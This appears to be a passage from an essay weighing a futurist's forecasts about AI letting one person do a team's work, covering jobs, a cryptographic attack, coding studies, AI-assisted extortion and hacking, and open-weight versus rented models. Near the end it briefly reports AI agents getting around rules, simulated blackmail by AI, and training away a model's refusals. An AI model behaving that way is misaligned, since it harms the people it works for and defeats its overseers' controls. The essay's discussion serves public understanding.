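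By 2026 he was much gloomier about people who work in technology. In July, Weissberg (2026) reported in *בחסות ה-AI הייטקיסטים יבינו שאין להם ברירה וילכו לצווארון הכחול* ("Thanks to AI, tech workers will realize they have no choice and will go blue-collar") his prediction that AI would leave many of them no choice but to take up manual work. Tzezana repeated the forecast on 1 December at a *Globes* business conference, which Nevo Shapir (2026) covered in an article with a headline about whether tech workers would become plumbers. Another speaker, the trend researcher Adi Yoffe, suggested cutting the full-time job "into pieces" instead, which seems to mean combining several smaller jobs.

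Tzezana made part of the case for plumbing in a museum talk around the time of the book. Hayadan reported his explanation that if a robot loses a screw from its leg, everything it has learned about walking may become useless, while a person with an injured leg can limp or lean on a stick. Old houses are full of similar surprises. But robots have improved since then, and Hayadan has more recently described Chinese models that get up immediately after a fall. Weissberg and Tzezana also discussed the possibility that people will come to prefer robots to humans, so the trades may be only a temporary refuge.

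Hayadan also reports on a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that found a sharp fall in young people's employment in software development, marketing and accounting since ChatGPT appeared. This gives some support to Tzezana's view that AI is putting pressure on office jobs, but it does not show that people are moving into manual trades. If many did, they would compete with existing plumbers and electricians, and pay might fall.

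The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. In 2022 Tzezana expected drive and curiosity to separate the winners from the losers. By 2026 he expected many technology workers to lose their careers, even though they were among the first to learn the new tools. Both forecasts could be right if a few people do extremely well. According to Hayadan, the head of the software company ClickUp has proposed organizing a company this way, with fewer employees, more automation and salaries of up to a million dollars a year. Effort would help people compete for those jobs without increasing the number available.

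### A signature scheme and a sick dog

The attack on HAWK is probably the best evidence that one person with AI can now do the work of a team of experts. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Its designers built it to resist attacks from future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an official American standard.

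Experts had examined the cryptographic scheme HAWK for two years without breaking it. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher and the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times less. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com. Nobody had put it into use, so the discovery prevented harm.

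The model ran for 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use. A government or a large company could easily afford that, and a university department might, but few private individuals could. The researcher also needed access to Mythos, which money alone could not secure at first. Hayadan reported that Anthropic had chosen to release the model gradually because of its hacking abilities.

A cheaper case comes from Australia, where Paul Conyngham, an AI consultant with no formal medical training, used AI to help design a cancer vaccine for his dog Rosie. The Decoder reports that, on ChatGPT's recommendation, he paid $3,000 to have the genes of both the dog and the tumour sequenced, and that he used other AI systems to choose a target and design the vaccine. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February, and most of her tumours shrank dramatically, according to Fortune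 (2026). Pall Thordarson, who heads the RNA Institute at the University of New South Wales, said the case showed that technology could "democratize" the design of cancer vaccines.

Hayadan was wrong to say in its headline that Conyngham had cured his dog, because some of the tumours did not respond. He also relied on university researchers and their laboratory, and one animal is not enough to judge how well such a vaccine works in general. Still, AI let an outsider start a project that he could hardly have planned by himself a few years earlier, and made him a useful partner for the specialists.

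### How much of the extra code becomes software

Programming is a better test of Tzezana's "one man team" because millions of programmers use AI and their work leaves records that researchers can count.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra output was not simply mistakes. But developers told to double their output may split their work into smaller pull requests, so the count is a poor measure of how much more useful the software became.

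Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release would take more than twice as much coding as before. Downloads did not keep pace with either increase, which means that the extra programs found few extra users.

Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. AI speeds up the writing most, so these other steps limit how fast the project moves. A person working alone has to do all of them, although she doesn't have to wait for colleagues to approve her changes.

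The gains are also uneven. An analysis of data from CircleCI, which makes tools for testing and releasing software, found that a minority of teams became dramatically more productive while others wasted much of their time fixing faulty AI code, according to Hayadan. This fits Tzezana's prediction that some people would race ahead of others, but it does not show that courage and curiosity explain the difference, since the successful teams may have had better tests or simpler products from the start.

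### Crime by one person or a few

Criminals need less than software companies do, because they don't have to make a product that people like and can profit even if they fail against most targets.

In August 2025 Anthropic described such a case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Extortion on this scale would once have required several people with different skills.

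A larger attack on Mexican government agencies began that December. The Israeli security company Gambit Security investigated it. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) attributes the attack to a single unknown user who stole tax and voter information, while Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* describes a group of at most five amateurs who hacked nine government organizations. According to Live Science, Gambit concluded that AI can give small groups the speed and scale of a larger team.

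AI's share of the success is less certain. Hayadan notes that another security company, Covert Swarm, believes the attackers already had some access to the servers, although the conversations Gambit recovered show Claude helping them get in. The attackers also built a system for forging tax certificates, but a proper electronic check would have exposed the forgeries.

This essay in Hayadan, which regularly publishes Tzezana's articles, extends the idea of his 2022 talk to crime. Tzezana expects a world in which "every smart person has the power of entire teams", including teenagers whose aims nobody can guess. Hostile states are easier to predict because they usually have understandable reasons for attacking a government office. He concludes that defenders will need AI of their own.

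The Mexican case also complicates the book's picture of states watching helpless citizens. A few people defeated the Leviathan, but this did not free the ordinary Mexicans whose records they stole. Those citizens had already lost control of their data when they had to trust the state with it, and they lost control again when it was stolen. Governments may also respond to such attacks by watching everyone more closely, as the United States did after the terrorist attacks of 2001.

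### Who controls a rented tool

Most people who use a powerful AI model rent it from the company that made it. The model runs on the company's computers, and the company sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can close an account. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the Mexican attack. The company also said it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, and that its newer models contain probes that can disrupt misuse.

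These controls protect the public, but they require the company to examine what its customers do. Customers may give a model their business plans, medical questions and private letters. A person who gains power from AI also gives the company, a "shark" in the book's terms, more data and comes to depend on it. A government that wants to stop a journalist or an opposition group from using AI might only need to pressure a few companies.

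Open-weight models make people less dependent on AI companies, because anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own computer. A person with a copy can keep using it even if the maker changes its rules or goes out of business, and nobody else needs to see their requests. They can also train the model further for a special purpose, such as an uncommon language or a rare disease.

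Open-weight models are also good enough to matter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) estimated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as December's best public models by around March 2027. The estimate combines benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular skill could be wider or narrower. It also excludes models that companies have not released to the public.

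The same freedom helps criminals. There is no account to ban and no company watching for suspicious requests, and a skilled user can train away many of a model's refusals. Hayadan's essay on Mexico warns that people can now imitate Claude Code, the programming tool used in the attack, with open models. A three-month gap gives defenders a little time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar tools of their own, but many organizations take longer than that to update their software.

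Downloading a model does not make a person fully independent either. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most users would have to rent servers. They could choose among many providers, and a network like the Cloud could share the cost. But they would still rely on companies to train the next model and give it away, and those companies could stop at any time.

Tzezana is less confident than he was in the museum talk that whoever holds the tool will control it. Back then, he worried about countries using AI, including for cyberattacks that could paralyse their rivals. Hayadan's *futurology* records that by 2024 he was writing about battles between Ukrainian and Russian robots and about researchers who had trained an AI to act maliciously.

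On 12 October 2026 Tzezana warned the heads of Israeli technology companies about AI agents that get around rules and exploit loopholes. According to Blizovsky, he compared progress in AI to the "desert kites" of the Middle East, ancient hunting traps whose low stone walls gradually led animals into an enclosure. In his comparison, each improvement in AI looks limited and useful by itself. His examples included simulated blackmail and a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models.

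The lecture called for isolating such systems, supervising them and testing their safety. A company can take these precautions for the models it rents out, though its customers have to trust it to take them. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is solely responsible for them, and a criminal has little reason to follow them.
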